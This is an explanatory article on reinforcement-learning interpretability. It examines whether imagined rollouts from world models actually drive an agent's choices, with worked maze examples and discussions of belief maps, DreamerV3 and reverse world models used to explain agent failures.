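# Imagined futures in reinforcement learning: rollouts added after the fact and rollouts that drive an agent's choices

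## What it means for a rollout to drive a choice

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A robot in a maze might lose 1 point for every step and gain 10 at the exit. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more total reward. The return is the total reward from the present step to the end of the task. (Many systems count later rewards for less than earlier ones, but the examples below do not.) A value is an estimate of the return that will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation, in which case it is usually called a Q-value. In the maze, a step into a dead end loses the same 1 point as a step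 towards the exit, but the step towards the exit should have a higher value because it leads to a higher return.

Some agents also have a world model, which has learned to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and an action. The predicted situation can be fed back into the model with another action to predict the one after that, and this can be repeated for any number of steps. The resulting sequence of future situations, actions and rewards is called a rollout, or imagined trajectory. The word comes from backgammon, where players estimated how good a position was by rolling the dice and playing it out to the end many times. A rollout may consist of pictures, or of strings of numbers that people can't read without a decoder.

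People who supervise an agent have good reason to want to see its rollouts. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) describes a self-driving car that might run a red light to save time; someone who foresees this can intervene. Robot developers already offer such displays. *GreenWAM* (2026), on a robot policy that predicts video together with its actions, presents the decoded predictions as a view of the policy's imagination. An overseer who uses rollouts to learn what an agent is aiming at needs to know whether the agent used them to choose. A rollout that ends in a crash is evidence about why the agent chose as it did only if the agent used that rollout. Otherwise it is a forecast by a second program, which may be a good forecast but doesn't explain the choice.

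### The formal contrast

Write o for the observation, a for the action, π for the policy and τ for a rollout. In the post-hoc case the agent computes

a = π(o)

and a separate model produces τ, before or after, for somebody to look at. In the driving case the agent computes

a = f(o, τ₁, …, τₖ)

where f is whatever procedure turns the observation and the k rollouts into an action. Watching the agent will not separate the two cases. A post-hoc rollout can agree with the action every single time, because the observation feeds both of them and because the people who built the display usually let π pick the actions inside the rollout. To separate them, somebody has to set the rollout by hand. Let P(a | o, do(τ)) stand for the probability of an action when an experimenter has put τ in place and left the observation alone. In the post-hoc case this equals P(a | o) for every observation and every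 rollout. In the driving case there is at least one observation, and at least one pair of rollouts, for which the two probabilities differ.

At a fork in the maze, the world model predicts that the left corridor reaches the exit in three steps and the right corridor in five, so the returns are 10 − 3 = 7 for the left rollout and 10 − 5 = 5 for the right. One robot is a planner. It runs the model down both corridors, compares the returns and goes left. Another robot has a fixed policy that learned by trial and error to go left here, and its engineers have attached the same world model to show on a screen what lies down each corridor. If the planner had a screen too, it would show the same rollouts, and both robots go left.

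An experimenter rewrites the end of the left rollout so that the third step leads into a pit, with a reward of −7. This brings the return to −3 − 7 = −10. The real corridor and the camera image are unchanged. The planner compares −10 with 5 and goes right. The fixed policy goes left, even though the rollout on its screen shows a pit.

### Two cases in between

The planner at the fork uses decision-time planning, which Alver and Precup (2022) define in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* as a computation whose output is a single action for the current state. The agent unrolls its model from that state, estimates the value of each option, acts, and usually discards the estimates. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies MuZero, which chooses moves by searching a learned model, as a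 decision-time planner.

In background planning, the agent uses rollouts before it acts to improve a stored set of values or a policy. When the time comes to act, it only looks up the result. Dreamer, the best-known modern example, trains its policy on rollouts but does not consult them when acting. The network's weights θ are a function of many past rollouts, but the policy computes the action a = π_θ(o) without taking a rollout τ as input.

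Suppose the robot at the fork has stored values of 7 for left and 5 for right, and each training rollout moves a stored value a tenth of the way towards the rollout's return. One rollout that ends in the pit lowers the value of left from 7 to 5.3. A second lowers it to 3.77, below the value of right, and the robot turns right from then on. These rollouts caused the choice, but editing one at the moment of choice does not change that choice, as with the fixed policy. An overseer who runs the same model today gets a new rollout, not one of those that shaped the weights, and the model may have changed since then.

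In the other intermediate case, a policy receives rollouts as input but relies on them only partly. For example, a robot might score each corridor by giving its stored value a weight of 0.9 and the rollout a weight of 0.1. Before the edit, left scores 7 and right scores 5. After the edit, left scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−10) = 5.3, so the robot still goes left and its action doesn't reveal the rollout's influence. That influence would show in the action probabilities if the robot chose at random with odds set by the two scores. Under the softmax, the usual formula for this, the chance of going left would fall from 88% to 57%.

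| How the agent chooses | Action after the left rollout is set to −10 | What would make it turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planning | Right | Any left rollout with a return below 5 |
| Fixed policy, separate world model | Left | No edit to a rollout |
| Policy trained on rollouts | Left | Two such rollouts during training |
| Policy that gives the rollout a tenth of the weight | Left, by a smaller margin | A left rollout with a return below −13 |

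Some agents make only partial use of rollouts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let nine models that work with images and text try out an action in a simulator before taking it. Some models called the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and about 15% of the time the agents misused the futures it returned, for instance by overriding them with a confident guess of their own. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so poor predictions cannot explain the results there. The models, which included GPT-5, are well behind current ones, so the rates may be out of date, but an agent can still have an accurate rollout in its input and act on something else.

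*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models in robotics and driving, sets a related condition. It calls a world model actionable when using the model changes a decision and the change improves the outcome, given the same controller and the same amount of computing. An imagined rollout that merely looks right does not qualify. This condition is stricter than influence because it requires a better outcome. A planner with a bad model may follow its rollouts into a wall, and an overseer wants to know about that planner as much as about a good one. The condition is also looser, because the "decision" may be an update to a policy in training, so it includes background planning.

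### Four questions about one rollout

A rollout on a screen raises four questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Does it match what will happen in the world?
- Does it match what the agent will do?
- Does it match the experience from which the agent learned its values?
- Did it affect the action?

Most published checks test whether rollouts match what happens in the world. *GreenWAM*, for example, compares the camera frames the policy predicted with those recorded after the robot moved, and measures the result against a baseline that repeats the last frame. A good score doesn't show whether the rollouts influenced the robot's choices. The fixed policy at the fork could be paired with a perfect simulator, and the simulator's rollouts would still have no effect on the choice. Rollouts can also drive the planner's choice when they are wrong. If the left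 exit has been walled up but the model doesn't include the wall, the planner still goes left because of the mistaken rollout.

A rollout can predict an agent's behaviour very well without having any influence on its choices. Chung and colleagues trained world models alongside two kinds of agent that did not use them. They ran each agent's policy inside its model and gave the resulting rollouts to a network that predicted the agent's next five actions. When the model was accurate, these predictions were better than those made from the plans of agents that did plan. A rollout can also drive one choice but fail to predict later ones. MuZero runs a new search at every step, so the rollout that determined its current move may be wrong about the move after next.

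The question about learned values is most often forgotten. A Q-value summarizes a great deal of past experience in one number, and a simulator run today may not resemble that experience. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) lists several sources of mismatch: chance in the environment, differences between training and deployment, biases in the learning method, and replay buffers (the stores of past experience from which many agents learn repeatedly). Suppose the left corridor ended in a pit in half of the robot's training runs. The average return for left was then (7 − 10) / 2 = −1.5, so the robot learned to go right. If the pit is now gone, an accurate simulator shows a return of 7 for left and 5 for right, but the robot still turns right, and nothing in the display explains why.

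### The intervention test and its limits

Only the question of whether a rollout influences the agent's choice calls for an intervention test. The experimenter holds the real observation fixed, replaces the rollout with another, and compares the agent's actions, or preferably its action probabilities, before and after. Comparing the agent with a second one trained without rollouts is a weaker method, because two training runs produce two different networks. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) argues that comparing separately trained robot policies cannot establish whether a generated future affects the action when the policy runs, so the study corrupts the future inside one trained policy and keeps the rest fixed.

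If editing a rollout clearly changes the agent's action even once, the rollout can affect the agent's choices. Seeing no change is much weaker evidence that the agent ignores its rollouts, because that claim covers every observation and every possible edit. If no connection runs from the world model to the policy, the design alone shows that edits can't affect the action, and no test is needed. The test is useful when the connection exists but nobody knows how much the policy relies on it.

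An agent that does plan can still give a null result for several ordinary reasons. If an experimenter at the fork edits the right rollout from 5 down to −10, the planner still goes left, because right was already losing. Averaging can also hide an edit. If the planner scores each corridor by the mean of 50 rollouts, spoiling one of the left ones lowers the mean only from 7 to 6.66, and it takes six spoiled rollouts to change the robot's choice. Some situations are also so easy that the policy's first guess matches the planner's answer. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off MuZero's search at test time. Performance fell only a little in most of their tasks, but search was crucial in the board game Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Removing the rollouts entirely and measuring reward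 is a coarser test than editing a rollout, but the results still show how testing only easy tasks can lead to the wrong conclusion about an agent.

Positive results can mislead too. When a neural network receives a rollout unlike anything in its training, its output may change simply because the input is strange. If the left rollout is replaced with static, a robot may well turn right, stop or spin, but none of this shows that it weighs predicted returns. Experiments therefore need a control, such as the one Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and has no separate world model. They found what looked like plans in its internal activations and edited these to send it down a longer path than usual. In one set of puzzles, edits at the network's last layer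 worked 98.8% of the time. Random edits of similar size produced the same detour 27.8% of the time, with very wide variation between edits. Had the researchers tried only a single random edit, they might have read meaning into an arbitrary disturbance. The experiment also shows that an agent described as "model-free" can still be planning, even if it has no rollouts that anyone could display.

A better edit stays close to the rollouts the model produces, and the experimenter predicts its effect in advance. At the fork, adding a pit on the left should make the planner go right, while shortening the route to the left exit should leave it going left. Changing the colour of the corridor walls, with the same rewards, should make no difference. An agent that turns right after all three edits is reacting to the tampering, and its choice has little to do with the future in the rollout.

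## A Q-learner explained by a separate simulator

An agent trained by Q-learning needs no world model. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s (a state is a situation the agent can observe in full) and takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward r plus the best estimate available in the next state s′:

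Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Tabular Q-learning stores the estimates in a table with one cell for each state and action, while a deep Q-network (DQN) computes them with a neural network. In both cases the next state enters the update only as a number. If someone later asks why the robot at the fork went left, they can find that left scored 7 and right scored 5, but there is no record of what either number represented.

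### Running the policy through a learned model

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues simulate an agent's future with a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. If the task's designers have not provided a model, the researchers train one separately from the agent. Starting from the agent's present state, they use the policy to choose an action, take the model's most probable next state, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. Classifiers then translate the states on the path into terms a person can use, such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap".

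People usually want to know why the agent did one thing and not another, so the method also simulates an alternative. For example, someone might ask why the agent goes up and then right instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. Van der Waa and colleagues train a second set of values that favours the moves in the question and add it to the agent's own, because forcing those moves would show a path the agent might never follow by itself. The weight on the second set shrinks with the distance d from the present state as e^(−(d/σ)²), where σ is a distance the designers choose. It falls from 1 at the start to about 0.0001 at 3σ, by which point the simulated agent has gone back to its usual behaviour. The explanation lists what happens on one path and not on the other. In their example, a small grid with traps, a forest and a monster, the alternative route might be the only one that passes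 next to the monster.

As with the fixed policy at the fork, the simulator plays no part in the choice, but the wording of the explanations hides this. Their first-person template begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a", which presents a second program's forecast as the agent's own expectation. The Q-learner has only low values in its table for the actions that led to a monster, and it does not predict meeting one.

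Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent. People preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and they preferred explanations with plenty of information. The researchers did not test whether the participants actually understood the agent better afterwards.

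The method is also weak when chance plays a large part. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, the most probable path over ten steps is ten successes in a row, which happens in only 0.6% of cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and adds that small errors in a learned model accumulate over a long rollout. Its method skips the rollout and learns a separate estimate for each number of steps ahead, such as the probability of a collision five steps from now if the agent takes a given action and then follows its policy. This can be done for a finished policy without access to its internal workings. The explanation is still post-hoc, because the agent doesn't use the new estimates to choose its actions.

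Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, use the same model to train the policy and to explain it. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to what the agent intends. It does remove one source of mismatch, since the explanation no longer depends on a model that played no part in the agent's training. An ordinary Q-learner, however, is trained without such a model, so it can't be explained this way.

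### Two routes with the same value

Yau and colleagues argue that a simulation made after training cannot show what the agent was trying to bring about. Their Theorem 1 states that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcome from a conventionally trained Q-learner after training. The proof uses a small task with two equally good routes, written as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies a task's states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

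In the maze, such a task might have a pillar between the robot and the exit, with a path above it and a path below it that each take three steps and have a return of 7. Two robots learn the task, one breaking ties by going up and the other by going down. They follow different routes, but their tables are identical once they have finished learning. No calculation that takes only the table as input can give "above" for one robot and "below" for the other.

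The proof is sound, but it proves less than the word "impossible" suggests. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, read it as a single counterexample, which shows only that recovery sometimes fails. The counterexample also depends on the tie. If the lower path took four steps, the table would rank the upper one higher, and anyone with an accurate map of the maze could work out the route. Even with the tie, the policy includes the rule for breaking it, so an observer with the whole policy and an accurate model can simulate which way each robot goes. The theorem therefore does not rule out predicting behaviour by forward simulation, which can work well.

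The theorem does establish that nobody can tell from a value alone which future it was learned from, and this is true even when the values of two actions are not tied. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, up has a value of 3.26 and down has 3.52. The values are close, but going up gives one large reward at the end, while going down gives a small one at nearly every step. Adding up the discounted expected rewards gives the value, but nobody can work backward from the value to the rewards. An accurate simulator would recover them here if the drone learned in the same world that the simulator describes. When the two worlds differ, as with the corridor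 that used to end in a pit, neither the value nor the simulator shows what the agent learned from.

### Belief maps

The remedy of Yau and colleagues is to collect the missing information during training. Beside each value Q(s, a) they keep a belief map H(s, a), which is a table with a cell for every state and action in the task. Each cell holds the number of times the agent can expect to pass through that state and action after starting with a in s, with later visits discounted. The update copies the form of Q-learning:

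H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 in the cell for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This table replaces the reward in the Q-learning rule and records the visit to that cell, while the map of the next state replaces the value of the next state.

If R is the table of rewards, then multiplying each cell of H(s, a) by the matching cell of R and adding up the products gives the value:

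H(s, a) · R = Q(s, a)

Multiplying the update for H by R gives the update for Q. If both tables start at zero and learn from the same steps in the same order, H multiplied by R therefore equals Q after every update, including early in training when both tables are still wrong. The proof assumes that a given action in a given state always earns the same reward.

A corridor of two squares, A and B, illustrates the rule. Moving from A to B earns −1, and moving from B to the exit earns 9 (10 for the exit minus 1 for the step). The learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting.

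| | Q at A | Map at A (visits to A, B) | Q at B | Map at B (visits to A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| After one run | −0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 4.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| After two runs | 1.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 6.75 | 0, 0.75 |
| After many runs | 8 | 1, 1 | 9 | 0, 1 |

On the second run the target for A is −1 + 4.5 = 3.5, so the update moves A's value halfway from −0.5 to 3.5, to 1.5. The map gives the same number, since 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 9 = 1.5. After one run the map at A contains no visits to B, because the robot had not yet learned anything about B when it updated A. The map therefore shows that the low value of −0.5 comes from a future that stops after one step.

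The map also explains why the robot avoids the left corridor because of a pit that is no longer there. The robot's value for going left was −1.5. If the 10 points belong to the exit square and the −7 to the pit, a map built during training holds one visit to each of the three corridor steps and about half a visit each to the exit and the pit. Weighting each reward by its visits gives −3 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−7) = −1.5.

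Yet the belief map would fail the intervention test just as the simulator does, because the agent chooses by comparing Q-values. If an experimenter erased the pit from H and left Q alone, the robot would still turn right. The map accurately records the experience behind the values, but the agent doesn't use it when it acts. The map also holds expected visits without their order, so it isn't a rollout. For example, half a visit to the exit and half a visit to the pit don't show when either would happen. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise this omission.

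H · R = Q is guaranteed only when Q and H are stored in tables. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the outputs for others, and the networks for Q and H change in different ways, so H · R can stop matching Q. Comparing the two would catch only some of the errors, because many maps give the same sum. In the two-square corridor, a map with ten visits to A and two to B also gives 8. Size is another obstacle, since the taxi task described below has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 pairs, and a complete set of maps for it has 9 million cells.

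Towers and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown such decompositions by state to work in complex environments. They split the value by time instead. Their network outputs the next several expected rewards for each action, plus one number for all later rewards, and the agent picks the action with the largest total. They retrained existing DQN agents for Atari video games this way with little loss of performance. The predicted rewards drive these agents' choices, since raising one raises that action's total. But the retrained network is a new agent that learned partly by imitating the old one, and its predictions aren't evidence of what the old one had learned.

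### Blackjack, cartpole and taxi

To show that belief maps and forward simulation can disagree, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed replay buffer, so it learned from the same few hands over and over. The futures in its belief map differed from those produced by playing its policy forward in the real game.

For example, the buffer might hold four cases of drawing a card on 18, three of them with a 3, which makes a perfect 21. The agent would then learn that drawing on 18 is an excellent move. With a full deck, the chance of a 3 is only one in thirteen, and the chance of going over 21 and losing is ten in thirteen. A simulation with the real odds would show the agent throwing away good hands for no visible reason. The belief map would put three quarters of its weight on 21, which explains why the agent draws.

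The experiment shows that such cases exist. At first, the NeurIPS reviewer who had questioned the theorem could not see what belief maps added, since simulating the agent is simple. After seeing the blackjack result, the reviewer accepted that the mismatch was the point of the method, but thought the result showed only that such cases "can be engineered". The meta-review of the paper by Yau and colleagues likewise called the mismatch a major assumption and asked for evidence of it in real-world settings. The criticism seems fair, because an agent that plays millions of fresh hands will learn something close to the real odds, and its belief map will then look much like a simulation. The case for belief maps is strongest where an agent learns from a fixed dataset or where the world has changed since training.

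The other two experiments are less informative. In cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a DQN's belief maps were blurrier than a tabular agent's. In taxi, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination on a small grid, Yau and colleagues compared different agents' maps to show where their expected routes diverged. The same reviewer looked at the taxi pictures and could not find the bias that the paper attributed to the DQN. Another reviewer wanted a stronger test of all the maps, such as checking them against an agent whose intentions the researchers already knew, or using a map to change an agent's behaviour.

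### Extracting a model from a policy

Belief maps have to be planned for before training begins. More recent work examines how much an observer can recover from a finished policy. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can calculate an environment's transition probabilities from the policy of any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The observer only needs to give the agent goals and watch its first action, without access to its internals.

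The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens with an unknown probability p each time the agent pushes it. The agent presses a green or red button, then pushes the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent chooses the likelier outcome, so the button it presses shows the observer which one that is. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the agent presses red when k = 2. The chance of at most three is 65%, so it presses green when k = 3. The observer sees the switch at 3 out of 10 and estimates p as 0.3.

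A real agent makes mistakes. Richens and colleagues let δ stand for its failure rate, so that it reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, and n for the depth of the goals, meaning the number of sub-goals in sequence. The error in the estimate is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With ten pushes, the goal has depth 21, and for p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 the error is at most 0.15. With a hundred pushes, it is at most 0.05. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and that its probabilities do not change. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. In a test on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities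 with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Such an agent may sometimes press either button, but when one option is much more likely to succeed, it has to press that button more than half the time, so the observer can still find the switch. The paper also extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes, and requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals.

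None of this justifies the simulator's explanation of an ordinary Q-learner. The robot at the fork learned one task with one set of rewards and does not take goals as input, so we cannot probe it by giving it different goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is competent only at goals decided by its next step, its policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

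For agents that do meet the conditions, the method recovers the probabilities of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent has learned about it. The difference matters in cases like the blackjack agent with its lucky buffer. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure would return the agent's own model of the world if its choices were nearly optimal according to that model, but this assumes that it has one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive limits on how well an observer can predict what it will do in new environments from its behaviour alone.

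An agent also need not consult a model that can be recovered from it, and Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show what the agent uses the model for. An enormous lookup table with the best action for every history and every goal would satisfy all their conditions. An observer could query the table about the door and extract the right probability, even though choosing an action only involves looking up a row. The extracted model is the observer's copy, so editing it would not change which buttons the agent presses.

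## Dreamer: a policy trained on rollouts that it does not consult when acting

Dreamer, a family of agents from Google, learns its own world model and trains its policy inside it, whereas a Q-learner has no world model unless someone adds one. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) contrasts the first version with PlaNet, an earlier agent whose world model Dreamer borrowed. PlaNet searches through many predicted action sequences before every action, while Dreamer uses the predictions to train a network that then computes actions without searching.

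The third generation, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes each of its parts, so we can trace where it uses rollouts.

### From images to imagined rollouts

DreamerV3 has a world model, an actor (its policy) and a critic, which estimates values. The world model works with compressed codes. At each step t it keeps a memory h of what has happened so far and a code z for the current image x:

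h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

The sequence model f updates the memory h with the previous code and action. The encoder q then produces a code z from h and the new image. The dynamics predictor p predicts that code from h alone, and training moves the prediction ẑ and the code z closer together. Once the predictions are accurate, the model can use ẑ in place of z and continue without new images. Other parts predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder reconstructs the image from h and z, which forces the codes to hold enough information about the scene.

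A training rollout starts from a moment in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action from h and z, the sequence model updates the memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. This repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The rollout doesn't use the decoder, so anyone who wants to watch it has to decode it separately.

The critic estimates the rewards that lie beyond the last step. DreamerV3 combines its estimates with the predicted rewards to get a return R for each step of the rollout, and weights the update to the actor by

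(R − v) / max(1, S)

where v is the critic's value for that state and S is the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A positive weight makes the action more likely in that state and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the critic values the fork in the maze at 6 and the spread is 17. A rollout that goes left and reaches the exit, with a return of 7, has a weight of 1/17, or about 0.06. One that goes left into the pit, with a return of −10, has a weight of −16/17, or about −0.94, and pushes the actor away from the left corridor much harder. (A further term in the update rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied.)

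Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so a 16-step rollout covers 0.8 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the first 16 steps would contribute less than 5% of the return if rewards arrived at a steady rate. The actor learns about everything later through the critic's estimate of the return, a single number that, like a Q-value, doesn't show which future events it reflects. Even if every training rollout were saved, only those that began within a second of getting a diamond would show one.

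### The moment of action

When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, the sequence model updates the memory, the encoder turns the new image into a code, and the actor samples an action:

a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t)

Hafner and colleagues state that Dreamer chooses actions "without lookahead". PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has its own version of DreamerV3, and its documentation likewise describes connecting the encoder, the state estimator and the actor for acting.

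| Part of DreamerV3 | Runs during training rollouts | Runs when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Yes | Yes, one step to update the memory |
| Encoder | Only for the starting state | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | Yes | No |
| Reward and continuation predictors | Yes | No |
| Decoder | No | No |
| Critic | Yes | No |
| Actor | Yes | Yes |

Deleting every part marked "No" in the last column would not change how a finished agent acts, so DreamerV3 needs no intervention test.

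The world model still matters when the agent acts, because it supplies both of the actor's inputs. Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the codes and found that performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing images. Editing h or z could change the action, but these describe the past and the present. The memory may also contain some information about what is likely to happen next, since it is trained to predict the next code. Bush and colleagues found plans in the activations of an agent with no world model. DreamerV3's design rules out only an influence from rollouts that somebody generates with the world model, so its activations could also contain plans.

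The rollouts have a large effect during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the next version of the agent, which first learns to copy recorded human play in Minecraft. It then improves that policy on rollouts from a frozen world model, without interacting with the game. The second phase made the policy more successful and faster at reaching the milestones on the way to a diamond, with the largest gains on the hardest ones. These gains come from training on rollouts, since the second phase starts with the policy from the first. The finished agent found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

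Dreamer's actor does not always do what a search through its own world model would recommend. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, tested a variant of Dreamer on simulated robot tasks. They took 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents, searched the world model for a better plan, and ran both the plan and the actor's choice from the same simulator state. The plan earned more in about a third of cases, so the search and the actor disagreed at least that often. But the search did not reliably improve results. When they let it override the actor for 50 steps at a time, it turned 25 of the actor's 1,054 failures into successes and 31 of its 746 successes into failures. An observer who treats the best rollout in Dreamer's world model as the agent's plan may therefore mispredict what the agent will do.

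Permanently adding a planner to Dreamer produces a different agent, in which rollouts do drive the actions. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) combines Dreamer with a planner that starts from the actor's proposed actions and adjusts them to raise the predicted return. The average score rose on all four reported tasks, for example from 182 to 298 on making a one-legged robot hop, but there were only three training runs per method.

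### A world model run backward

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses a DreamerV3 agent's world model to explain the agent's mistakes to people who are not AI experts. Suppose a kitchen robot walks past the stove when its owner wanted it to stop and cook. The ordinary, forward model can show what would have happened if the robot had cooked, but the owner already knows that and wants to know why the robot didn't.

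Singh and colleagues therefore add a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the desired action and the later state that action would have produced. The explanation is a picture of this earlier state, which they present as what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the desired action.

The reverse model trains alongside the forward one on the same stored experience. The researchers remove the rewards and continuation signals and reverse the order of the images. They also shift the actions, because the original data pairs each image with the action the agent took after seeing it, while a model that predicts backward needs the action that led to the image. Suppose the agent saw image 1, took action 1, saw image 2, took action 2 and saw image 3. The reverse model receives image 3 with action 2 and learns to predict image 2, then receives image 2 with action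 1 and learns to predict image 1.

To test the explanations, Singh and colleagues turned Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, into a kitchen and its surroundings. The agents had to make coffee from fictional recipes, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers deliberately overfitted each agent by training it in a kitchen that never changed, then sabotaged the kitchens in four ways.

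All 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, while the 33 in the control group did not. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases to describe the cause, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Sabotage | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
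|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant for every kind of sabotage. The treatment group also reported more satisfaction with the explanations (p ≈ 0.004), more trust (p ≈ 0.03) and a lower mental workload (p ≈ 0.0001). Both groups took about the same time, a little over three and a half minutes per failure. The higher trust is hard to count as a benefit, because everyone had just watched deliberately brittle agents fail four times.

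### What the generated image shows

Singh and colleagues told readers that the generated images show what the agent was expecting. The training method does not support that description. The reverse model learns which earlier states went with a given action and a given later state in the stored experience. By Bayes' rule, the probability it should assign to an earlier state s, given a later state s′ and an action a, is proportional to

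P(s′ | s, a) × π_data(a | s) × d(s)

where d(s) is how often s occurs in the data and π_data(a | s) is how often the agent took a there. The agent's behaviour does enter the formula, but as an average over everything in the buffer, including actions by earlier versions of the policy. A state can also score highly just because it is common.

A hypothetical coffee machine has a light that is either red or green and goes out once someone presses the button. In the stored experience, the robot saw the red light 900 times and pressed the button 90 of those times. It saw the green light 50 times and pressed the button 40 of those times. Given a full cup and a press of the button, the reverse model should put the probability of a red light at 90 / 130, or 69%, so its most likely picture shows a red light. But the robot presses the button only 10% of the time when the light is red, compared with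 80% when it is green, so an owner who turned the light red to get coffee would usually not get any.

One can check for this problem by giving the generated image to the policy and seeing whether it now chooses the desired action. Singh and colleagues don't report this test. It takes only one pass through the encoder and the actor, but the tester also has to choose which memory h to pair with the image, since DreamerV3's action depends on both.

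Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran this check on a different kind of image generator, using agents that played Pac-Man and Space Invaders and had five or six actions to choose from. The agents took the intended action on 46% to 70% of the generated images, depending on the agent. For an older method, from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), the range was only 17% to 28%, even though that method searches for an internal state in which the agent's policy prefers the intended action and then turns that state into an image. The reverse world model has no such search, so there is little reason to assume that its images would pass.

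Huber and colleagues also asked people to identify what mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. The average number of correct answers was 0.80 for people who saw no generated images, 1.18 for those who saw the older method's images, and 1.65 for those who saw the new ones. The researchers had predicted that the older images would mislead people and tested only for that, so the gain from 0.80 to 1.18 is at most suggestive. But people may well learn something useful from images that usually fail to produce the action they are supposed to explain. Good scores in the coffee study therefore cannot replace the missing check.

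Even an explanation that passed the check could mislead its reader if it described a situation that the agent is unlikely to bring about. *RACCER* (2023) gives the example of an explanation that an agent would have gone to a door if it had picked up the red key, when the agent's policy prefers the blue key. *RACCER* therefore favours alternative states that the agent would probably reach by following its policy.

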